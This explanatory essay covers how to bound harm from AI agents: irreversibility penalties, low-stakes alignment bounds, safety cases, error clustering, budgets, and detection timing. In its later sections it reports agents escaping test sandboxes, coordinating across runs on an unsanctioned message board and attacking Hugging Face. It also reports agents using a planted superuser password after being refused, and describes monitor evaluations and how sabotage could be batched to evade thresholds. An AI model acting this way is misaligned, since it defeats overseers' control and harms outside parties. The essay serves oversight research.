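Researchers have also tried to define irreversibility mathematically, so that an agent can avoid irreversible side effects without a list of everything it must not do. The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the state it would otherwise be in. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that this measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred.

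Their alternative is relative reachability. It looks at every possible state of the environment and measures how much harder each one has become to reach, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state after doing nothing, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x.

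In one test grid, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move. Neither move can be undone to restore the starting position, so the simple measure gives both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability gives the corner a higher penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, and the agent learned to take the longer route.

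A folder with three files works the same way. Each file is either present or deleted, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Without a backup, the agent can delete files but not restore them. Before it acts, it can reach all eight states. After it deletes one file, it can reach only the four states in which that file is gone, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, it can reach only the empty folder, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. If the agent can restore the files from a backup, the penalty is 0 in both cases, ignoring the time it takes to restore them.

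Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its task badly. Correcting the specification afterwards doesn't bring back the equipment. But the breakage would also have made many other goals harder to achieve, so the robot could have recognised it as a large change without knowing what its designers really wanted. The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and computes

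penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's designers usually divide this by the total score available after doing nothing. If the folder has one auxiliary goal per file, worth 1 if the agent can open that file and 0 otherwise, deleting one file costs 1/3 and deleting all three costs 1. Surprisingly, the goals don't have to be well chosen. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals could be enough to prevent a side effect.

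Both measures can miss delayed effects, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight, if they compare states only right after the action. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would happen with and without the action if the agent did nothing afterward. An operator who fills in the tool list should do the same.

But neither measure gives the size of a loss. In a folder of a hundred files, deleting one still has a relative reachability penalty of 0.5, because it rules out half of all possible states. Deleting all hundred does a hundred times the damage, but the penalty only rises to almost 1. The penalty for deleting one file is also the same whether it is a shopping list or the customer database. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback, but then the result again depends on somebody's weights.

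Computing the measures has become easier. Exact relative reachability was impractical to compute beyond small grids. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed learning from experience how irreversible a change is, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on attainable utility preservation. These advances help in training cautious agents, but they don't convert a penalty into an amount of harm, such as dollars lost or records leaked.

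### Four hard cases

A sent message is about as irreversible as an action can be. Khurdi published a human review of every tool in a simulated business system, and it marks the tool for sending notifications as irreversible and high-severity, whatever the notification contains. Relative reachability also can't distinguish a thank-you note from a leak, since neither can be unsent. But the harm depends on the text and on what the reader does with it. The travel company can still estimate the harm from fraud by asking how much each reader could pay out because of a message, which is $250,000 for the bookkeeper. This method requires a list of readers, and an agent that can write to anyone doesn't have one.

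Creating a credential belongs above the bottom of the list, even though it does no damage at first and deleting it takes seconds. Whoever holds the credential can do everything it allows until someone finds it, and restoring a backup may not remove it. Agents do use credentials they come across. When Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models under restricted permissions, the agents used a superuser password planted in a table in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused one of their requests.

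The safest entry for a created credential is therefore the harm from the worst call it makes possible. Christiano's ρ may be much smaller if only the agent has the credential, because his U assumes that the agent behaves well afterwards and so would delete it. But if the agent has posted the credential on a public page, an outsider may use it before the agent deletes it. Relative reachability misses a new credential because it counts only options that the agent loses. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, which Turner and colleagues included to give an agent less reason to avoid being switched off.

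An engineer can reverse a merged code change (one that has become part of the program a company runs) with one command, because version control keeps the old code. That restores the program but doesn't undo what it did in the meantime. If the new code published the passport numbers for an hour, restoring the old code doesn't make them private again. So the credential column should list what the running program can access, which may be far more than the agent can access directly.

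Khurdi adds a second way an action can be irreversible. In one test task, an agent must wait for a review board's approval before it moves a change to the next stage. The tool is reversible because anyone can set the stage back, but the agent will still have acted without approval. Khurdi calls such damage governance-irreversible. An operator who cares about compliance has to record it separately, because a list of tools and their undo commands doesn't include it.

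When an AI system gives advice, there may be no tool to list. If the travel company's manager asks an AI system whether to sign a ten-year lease, any loss comes from the manager's decision. As with messages, the operator can look at the worst decision the reader has the authority to make, but someone who can sign on behalf of the company could bankrupt it.

Checking whether the advice turned out to be correct doesn't always help either, because advice can change the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) simulated this with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to predictions. A company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of what the AI predicts. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction and the AI predicts 6, it makes 7.8. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same problem and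 cites an earlier argument that isolating a misaligned AI so that it can only answer questions doesn't make it much safer.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI that can only answer questions an oracle. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent and will give any answer that leads to its escape. One of their solutions is the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a list of answers that people have already checked. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no.

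For a system like this, the operator can find the worst case by checking the list. Suppose the travel company needs a conference hotel and has vetted four equally suitable ones, at $9,000, $9,600, $10,500 and $12,000. At worst, the oracle picks the most expensive, which is $3,000 more than the cheapest, so ρ is $3,000 however intelligent or hostile the oracle is. The company could restrict its email agent in the same way, to 30 approved templates with blanks only for dates and numbers of rooms. A wrong date could still leave a tour group without rooms, but the agent could no longer leak the spreadsheet or forge an invoice. It also couldn't negotiate a discount or answer an unexpected question.

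The bound is only as reliable as the checking of the possible answers. If nobody noticed that the cheapest hotel has no fire exits, the true ρ is much larger than $3,000. For questions with too many answers to check, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This is much less certain than comparing four hotels, because someone has to guess how little text a very capable system would need to cause harm.

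Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. This is meant to remove its motive for manipulating people, but it can still produce any answer. If the training didn't work as intended, the worst answer would be as harmful as before, so the design may make harm less likely without lowering ρ.

Even a perfectly checked list of safe answers covers only one answer at a time. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, when people trust only the 32 messages of up to five bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. Each half would be on the safe list, but together they could form any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked.

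## How damage adds up over several actions

An operator who knows ρ, the most harm one action can cause, still needs to know how much harm a hundred actions can cause before someone stops the system. The total is at most 100ρ, as long as ρ covers every situation the system can get itself into.

### Why k actions cost at most kρ

The argument is a version of one in Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*. Let V[t] be the expected utility, given everything that has happened before step t, if the AI is aligned from step t on. V[0] is then the value of good behaviour from the very beginning. Suppose instead that the system chooses its first k actions badly and people then correct it. The result is worth V[k], so the loss is V[0] − V[k], which is the sum of k smaller drops:

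V[0] − V[k] = (V[0] − V[1]) + (V[1] − V[2]) + … + (V[k−1] − V[k])

The values in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Each drop, V[t] − V[t+1], is on average the difference in value between two outputs at the same step. V[t] is the value of giving an aligned output y* at step t and staying aligned, which Christiano writes as U[t](y*). V[t+1] is, on average, U[t](y), the value of giving the system's actual output y and being aligned from then on. By definition, each difference is at most ρ, and there are k of them, so the total expected loss is at most kρ.

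U assumes good behaviour after each action, but the sum is valid even if the system behaves badly. If the travel company's agent deletes a booking and then fails to restore it, the deletion counts only for the small harm it would have done if promptly repaired. Each later action that delays the repair counts for the extra harm caused by waiting. So ρ can make an action look safer than it is if someone considers the action alone. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives a similar warning about valuing an action by what would follow if an expert took over. If the expert is much better than the system can ever become, this estimate can be far too optimistic.

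The bound applies to the average harm over chance events, so the harm in an unlucky run can exceed it. A hundred emails that each have a one in 1,000 chance of costing $250,000 have an expected loss of $25,000, but a single email could cost the full $250,000.

In other cases kρ is much too high. Deleting all of the travel company's bookings without a working backup costs about $244,000, so kρ for a thousand actions would be about $244 million. But the agent can't delete the same bookings a thousand times. When the total value within the system's reach is smaller than kρ, an operator can use that value as the bound instead. If neither kρ nor the total value has a limit, kρ is useless even for one action. Plaut (2025) proves in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a learner that always acts in its first round, whatever the situation, can then have an infinite expected loss.

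Robotics researchers Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved nearly the same sum a decade before Christiano's post, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, for systems that learn a task by copying an expert. Suppose the system departs from the expert's choice in a share ε of its T steps, and each departure adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The system's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, the system departs from the expert's choice once on average, which adds at most u. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. Otherwise it can grow in proportion to T.

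The theorem has two conditions that matter for AI agents. First, the error rate ε must be the rate in the situations the system itself gets into. If researchers measured it only in situations the expert gets into, the guarantee weakens from uTε to T²ε. When each step can add at most 1 to the total loss, the weaker bound in the example is 1,000, the largest total possible. Second, u must cover every state the system has any chance of reaching.

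### A lock with two keys

Suppose a lock with two keys keeps a tank of toxic gas shut, and an agent can turn one key at a time. The gas escapes only when both keys are turned. Turning either key alone releases nothing, and a well-behaved agent would then turn it back. Someone who tries every action only from the starting position will conclude that ρ is zero, and so will wrongly infer that two actions can do no harm.

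The derivation still holds. If the gas does harm D, then V[0] − V[1] is zero and V[1] − V[2] is D. ρ has to be the largest drop in *any* state that the system can bring about, which here is D. The mistake was to measure it only in the starting state. The bound for two actions is then 2D, which is correct but twice the real harm.

The travel company could have a lock like this without knowing it. Suppose it installs software that automatically pays invoices from accounts on a list of approved suppliers and holds all others. The agent can edit the list and submit invoices. Adding a false account to the list loses no money by itself, and a false invoice from an account that isn't on the list is held. But an agent that does both can empty the company's bank account. An inventory that rates each tool by the most harm one call could do today would list both tools as harmless.

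The operator also has to look at sequences of calls, and the number of sequences grows quickly with length. With 50 kinds of calls, there are 2,500 sequences of two, which one person could review given enough time, but more than 312 million sequences of five.

The harm an action does can also depend on things the agent didn't change. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *SABER* that resetting a database may be routine during development and catastrophic in a live service. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in sealed-off software projects and judged each run by everything the agent had done. They excluded runs where the model accomplished nothing useful or refused without good reason. In 21.0% of the remaining runs on average, harm came from a series of harmless-looking actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending its contents elsewhere. The figure ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% across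 models.

These percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to contain hazards. An AI judge also helped decide which runs counted. An action that looks harmless may not be harmless in Christiano's sense, since sending out the contents of a confidential file already causes a large drop in V. But the result suggests that agents will fairly readily take both actions in a harmful combination, often without an attacker telling them to.

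*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. One alternative is to simulate what the agent might do next. For comparison, the paper rebuilt a method of this kind that samples three possible futures at each step and looks two actions ahead. This added about 6.7 seconds per step, while the agent itself took only 3.9. Looking two actions ahead also wouldn't be enough to recognise the first step of a harm that takes four actions to complete.

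The informal note *low vs high stakes alignment*, which discusses Christiano's definition, describes a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless unless all the others are in place. By Christiano's measure, the first 99 steps do no harm and the last does D, so ρ is D and the bound for 100 actions is 100D. The note leaves open whether to count each precondition as already a harm or to call the whole sequence a high-stakes failure.

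Assigning damage of D/100 to each step would give the right total, but it would require knowing the list of preconditions. It may be more natural to say that the bad-action threshold Z is 100. If people always corrected the system within 50 actions, the deployment could be low-stakes even though kρ is enormous. So a small kρ is sufficient but not necessary for a deployment to be low-stakes.

Relying on Z like this is risky because people have little reason to notice or undo steps that do no harm on their own. After the agent has completed 99 preconditions, perhaps over several years, Z is down to one. Unless something regularly undoes the preparations, an operator has to count Z from the current state.

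### A safety case that counts bad actions

Buhl and colleagues build such a reset into their sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. The sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers a research agent used inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent questions that would take a person one to two weeks to answer, and it can use the datacentre freely for about 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

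The sketch depends on four main claims. The first is that the agent has learned to play a debate game well. In this game, two AI debaters argue over an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The second claim is that good play leads to wrong answers or actions in at most a small share ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps this share below a slightly higher limit ε. The fourth is that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

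For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues consider three dangers. The agent could falsify research, send malicious code out with its results, or escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first, arguing that effective sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, such as faking data or running misleading experiments, and that the agent can't take that many in a single run.

They have no good way to tell which errors the training signal misses or what those errors would lead to, so they assume that every error is as harmful as possible, as if a very competent adversary had chosen it. Even so, one reason to expect Z to be fairly large is that developers check the finished paper separately. They train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passes every debate.

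Buhl and colleagues give no value for Z. They would support the claim with threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attacker could proceed, but their sketch doesn't include any. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on a similar premise, that a system would need to make many consistent wrong safety judgements, over many queries or users, to produce highly dangerous outputs. This seems plausible for a false research paper that has to survive repeated checks, but less so for malicious code, where one working exploit in the exported files might be enough. In that case, Z would be one.

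A footnote in the sketch gives a version without a threshold, in which the total loss is at most

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's goal and covers the loss from adapting when the inputs change. The second covers errors that training never removes, about ε′T of them, each adding a loss of up to ρ. This term grows in proportion to T, so it eventually becomes larger than the first. If k is 10, ε′ is 0.001 and the hidden constants are one, this happens after 100 million actions. From then on, the permitted loss per action levels off near ρε′ instead of shrinking towards zero, so a long deployment no longer offsets a large ρ.

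Buhl and colleagues also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence:

- Training during deployment could make the agent more capable, so that it can sabotage research with fewer bad actions.
- The agent could mislead people slowly over many runs, with statements that are never technically false.
- The company might not follow its own procedure. Regular outside verification would help here.
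- Separate runs could work together, either because the agent interferes with the reset or because the same underlying model makes the same choices without any communication.

The objections about slow sabotage and cooperation between runs are hard to dismiss, because Z applies to each run separately. At two runs a day, an agent that takes one bad action per run takes 730 a year without coming near a Z of 20. Agents in separate runs may also find ways to coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes did so in July 2026, using an unsanctioned message board.

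A reset also does not change the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first fault would have been enough to recover 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. An AI model made these judgements, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they fit the worry that a reset agent may go wrong in the same way again.

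### When errors come together

Buhl and colleagues describe the last step, showing that the agent won't take Z bad actions, as a straightforward calculation from the number of actions, the error rate and Z. They don't give an example. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and Z is 20. The average run then contains one bad action. If errors are independent, the chance of at least 20 in one run is

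Σ C(1000, j) × 0.001^j × 0.999^(1000−j), with j running from 20 to 1,000,

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose which j actions are bad. This comes to about 10⁻¹⁹, which nobody would need to worry about.

But the same average is compatible with very different patterns:

| How the bad actions occur | Chance of at least 20 in one run |
|---|---|
| Independently, at a rate of 0.001 in every run | About 10⁻¹⁹ |
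| One run in ten has a rate of 0.01, and the others have no errors | About 0.0003 |
| One run in 1,000 is bad throughout | 0.001 |
| One run in 20 has exactly 20 bad actions | 0.05 |

If errors are concentrated in one thoroughly bad run in every 1,000, the chance of such a run is almost 10¹⁶ times higher than if errors were independent, even though the error rate is the same. At two runs a day, a chance of 0.001 per run gives a slightly better than even chance of at least one such run within a year.

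The second row could occur without malice, because some research questions may be ten times harder than average. The last row is the worst case for this error rate. If an operator knows only the average number of bad actions, the chance of reaching Z bad actions can be as high as that average divided by Z. An agent that was trying to do harm and knew Z would do best to group its bad actions into batches of exactly 20.

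*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example safety case that allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from AI agents that scheme. If errors are independent, the risk is well below this limit, but one bad run in 1,000 is 40 times what it allows. To meet the limit without assuming anything about how errors cluster, the operator would need an error rate below one in two million actions.

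There is good reason to think errors cluster. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. Mistakes within a run can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that agents' own earlier errors led to roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three agent benchmarks, though judging which steps were correct was partly subjective. Wang and colleagues found that the fault behind a failed run typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the failed runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

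Retraining during a run could break up a cluster. If developers can correct the agent within ten actions, a run that turns bad might never reach 20 actions. But this works only for errors the training signal detects, and the fourth claim is mainly about errors it misses.

Buhl and colleagues mention that a fuller version could use a probability distribution for ε instead of a single number. This would account for clustering if the distribution described how the rate varies from run to run. A distribution that described only the developers' uncertainty about one fixed rate would leave out the rare run that is bad throughout.

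### Capping the total

An operator can avoid much of this by limiting the total directly. A cumulative budget uses a counter outside the agent's control to track how much the agent has used of something that can do harm, such as money, customer records or messages. Before each action, the software checks whether the action would use more than is left in the budget, and blocks it if so.

The shop that lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50 has limited ρ, but a fast agent could still issue 10,000 refunds overnight and cost the shop $500,000. A daily budget of $2,000 caps the total the agent can pay out that day, however many refunds it attempts. This cap holds whether or not the errors are independent, and the shop doesn't need to know ρ, k or Z.

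The loss still depends on how long the problem lasts. If the agent goes wrong on Friday evening and someone stops it on Monday morning, it can use four daily budgets, or $8,000. Limiting refunds to $2,000 in any 24 hours, instead of resetting the counter at midnight, would reduce this to $6,000. If a person had to renew the budget once it ran out, the loss would stay at $2,000. But if customers are normally owed $1,500 a day, the agent would then stop paying legitimate refunds after a day or so unless someone renewed the budget.

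The counter has to cover all copies of the agent together, since 20 copies with $2,000 each could spend $40,000. It also has to keep its value through a restart. Wang and colleagues note that when current software restores an agent to an earlier state, the agent can repeat payments it has already made. If the counter were part of that state, the restart would also restore the budget the agent had spent since then.

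A budget limits only what it counts. The travel company could give its email agent a spending budget of zero, and the agent could still persuade the bookkeeper to pay out $250,000. Limiting the agent to 50 messages a day would cap k at 50 a day but would not reduce ρ, because a single message can carry 40,000 passport numbers. A limit of ten customer records a day would track the harm much more closely, but the software would have to recognise a record inside any attachment, including a scanned or encrypted one. Even then, the limit would count ten ordinary customers the same as ten people hiding from a violent relative.

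A budget also fails in the two-key lock case if neither turn uses up anything the software counts. Budgets therefore work best when the software counts the harm itself, as it does with refunds. For other harms, the operator still has to estimate the harm per unit, which raises the same problems as estimating ρ.

### What counts as one action

All these results depend on what the operator counts as one action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, using a simulated company's chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then waited for a reply until the run ended. It took 98 actions but changed only two things outside itself, by renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. Counting all 98 actions would make the run look much longer, and each action much less harmful,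 than counting only those two.

The choice of what counts as one action can decide whether a deployment seems low-stakes. In August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses the case to show that severe harm doesn't require great skill at avoiding detection. If the update counts as one action, that action caused the entire loss, but if each order counts as an action, the average loss was about $115 and a few average orders would not have ruined anyone.

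If an AI agent had installed the update, the second count would be the right one, because the agent would have made a single decision and the orders would have followed without any further choice.

The choice of unit also affects the calculation with 1,000 actions and a Z of 20. Suppose the actions are commands, grouped into 20 tasks of 50. If every command in a task is bad, that task alone contains more than 20 bad commands, so Z is one when the operator counts in tasks. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 commands is bad is about 63%. If the operator treats any task with a bad command as bad, and assumes every bad task is as harmful as possible, they will estimate a 63% chance of an unacceptable outcome, compared with 10⁻¹⁹ for the same agent when counting in commands.

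Counting by command and counting by task give different results because they make different assumptions about how bad commands cluster. Counting by command assumes that the 50 commands in a task go wrong independently, while counting by task assumes that if one command is bad, the agent has turned all 50 against the operator. If the agent plans a task as a whole, a bad plan can affect every command in it, so the task is the safer unit. Commands are a reasonable unit only if the operator has evidence that errors within a task are close to independent, or if something outside the agent can stop it between commands.

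## Time to detection and time to remediation

How much harm a faulty system does depends partly on how long it keeps acting. To measure this, an operator can note when each of these events happens:

- the first harmful action;
- the first signal, meaning any trace that someone could have noticed, such as a log entry, an automatic warning or a customer's complaint;
- recognition, when someone able to respond knows that the system is doing harm;
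- the stop, after which the system does no further harm;
- the end of repairs, when people have restored whatever they can;
- the return to service of a corrected system.

The time to detection ends when someone recognizes the problem, so an unread warning doesn't end it. The correction window ends when the system stops. Repair time is measured separately, because an operator can often switch a system off in a minute and then spend weeks restoring data. The return to service comes last, once retraining or some other correction has taken effect.

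### Harm during the window

If harmful actions come at a steady rate, the harm is roughly

harm during the window = harmful actions per hour × damage per harmful action × correction window in hours.

Suppose the travel company's agent starts booking rooms for the wrong month at 6 p.m. It makes ten such bookings an hour, and each costs $80 to fix. An employee notices at 8 a.m. and needs an hour to find the password needed to switch the agent off. The window is 15 hours and the harm is $12,000. If the fault begins on a Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, the window is 63 hours and the harm is $50,400.

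The company can also use the formula in reverse. Its limit is $20,000 and the fault costs $800 an hour, so someone has to stop the agent within 25 hours. Checking the bookings every morning, including weekends, would be enough for this fault. But no response is fast enough for the email that leaks 40,000 passport numbers, because that one email exceeds the company's limit of ten records.

If every action is harmful and does the maximum damage ρ, the formula gives the earlier bound kρ, where k is the number of actions taken during the correction window.

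The formula leaves out harm that continues after the AI is stopped. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional company that wants to use an AI agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. The paper lists code in shipped products among the timing problems for the company's safety case. Switching off the agent wouldn't remove its code from robots that customers had already bought, so the harm could continue until the company had updated them all.

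### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 shows how time to detection and time to remediation can differ. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a disused function, which kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

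From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Someone who had understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened at 9:30 and the harmful trades began.

At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident and no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved abnormally. The firm stayed connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the fault. Staff knew early on that something was wrong but spent much of the 45 minutes working out what it was and how to stop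 it, so faster alarms alone might have saved fairly little.

Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of about $115 on each, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million. However, the loss wasn't final when the trading stopped, as these figures assume. Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, so its eventual loss of over $460 million depended on the prices at which it could close those positions.

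Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person can respond that quickly, so only an automatic stop would have kept the window short enough.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents worked far more slowly when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI took days to notice. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests on computers that should have been cut off from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

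| Date in 2026 | Event | Place on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents take over an internal OpenAI server that supplies software packages | First harmful action inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Signal |
| July 5 | After the server fails, responders discover the takeover and disconnect it | Recognition and stop, for this server |
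| July 7 | The tests resume with new restrictions | Return to service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet by exploiting a different flaw | Second escape |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Main harm to Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it | Disclosure by the victim |
| July 19 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems | Detection by the operator |
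| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | Attribution |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | Disclosure by the operator |

OpenAI detected the activity six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended, so its monitoring did not shorten the attack. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The ten days in the headline are the time until Hugging Face learned who was responsible. Using that figure as the time to detection would overstate it considerably for Hugging Face and slightly for OpenAI.

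noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions in four and a half days. If the victim had been a small company with no security team, and the agents had kept up this pace from July 9 until OpenAI began containment on July 20, they would have taken about 43,000 actions. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on its victims to detect and stop an intrusion.

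Even attribution depended partly on luck. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

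The earliest missed signal came around May 26, more than six weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face began. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. As at Knight, part of the company had the information, but it had not reached anyone who would act on it.

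The restrictions of July 5 and 6 also show why an operator should be careful about when it counts remediation as complete. OpenAI's engineers blocked the route they had found and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents got out by another route the next day. The repair removed one flaw but did not change the agents' behaviour.

These delays may not be typical of OpenAI's products. The agents in the tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public services, and the company says its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own retrospective judgement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but excludes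 the June 27 alert and the July 19 detection.

Two other cases from 2026 have longer delays. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal on June 18. The company knew about it in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in tests from April onward, and the company disclosed this on July 30. The time from the first breach to disclosure gives at most an upper limit on the time to detection, because a company might notice a breach within a day and spend three months investigating it, or notice it only the day before the announcement.

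Early figures can also change. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited internal data, and its detailed reconstruction on July 27 added the action counts and the findings about customer content. Hugging Face later corrected the reported duration of the attack. Part of the delay may have come from the tools available. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis. An operator who plans to investigate incidents with an AI model should check beforehand that the model's safety filters will allow it.

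### Harm that nobody notices

The average detection time across many such cases would be too short, because incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from the data.

Suppose an operator's agents cause 100 harmful incidents. People notice 60 of them after one day, 20 after 30 days, and 20 never. The average time to detection for the 80 known incidents is about eight days. If the other 20 have each been doing harm for a year, the average over all 100 is already about 80 days and still rising. The median is one day whether or not the hidden incidents are included, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either.

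Recent deployments add to this bias, because an agent that started work three months ago can't have a recorded detection time of more than three months. Most of the published incidents with capable agents are from the past year, so a security hole that takes two years to find would be missing from them. Incidents that are easy to notice are also overrepresented. At OpenAI, the agents' heavy use made the internal server fail, and responders then found the takeover. Agents that used the server less might have kept their access for longer.

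Journalists and companies write more about dramatic failures than about mistakes that someone corrects within five minutes, which creates some bias in the other direction. The published delays may therefore be longer than is typical for everyday errors. But an estimate of the maximum harm depends on the longest delays, which are the most likely to be missing.

An operator can get better data by planting harmless errors. The travel company could arrange for a friendly hotel to receive ten wrong bookings, without telling its own staff, and record how many they notice and when. If they find seven within a week and never find the other three, the company can estimate its detection rate at about 70%, which it couldn't do from ordinary incident records. The estimate is rough with only ten bookings, and the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

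### How soon monitors notice

Automated monitors can check every action, so they might shorten the window greatly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon such monitors detect that a coding agent has started doing something it shouldn't.

The researchers began with 127 patterns of real incidents, taken from their own experience with deployed agents and from public databases. They had language models write pairs of agent runs for these patterns. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but one completes it faithfully and the other departs from it at a known step, for example by sending secrets to an outside address. Reviewers with security engineering backgrounds checked where each departure began. The full collection has 9,429 runs, averaging about 13 steps each.

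A monitor sees one step at a time and judges each before the agent carries it out. The main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected bad runs in which the first alert comes at the first bad step or within the next three. An alert before the first bad step doesn't count. The researchers compared four monitors on 108 bad and 108 clean runs from incident patterns that they hadn't used to develop the monitors.

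| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Clean runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 23% | 78% |
| 23 categories of fixed constraints | 24% | 8% | 25% |
| A language model that judges each step | 95% | 89% | 6% |
| Text patterns first, language model for unclear cases | 76% | 40% | 44% |

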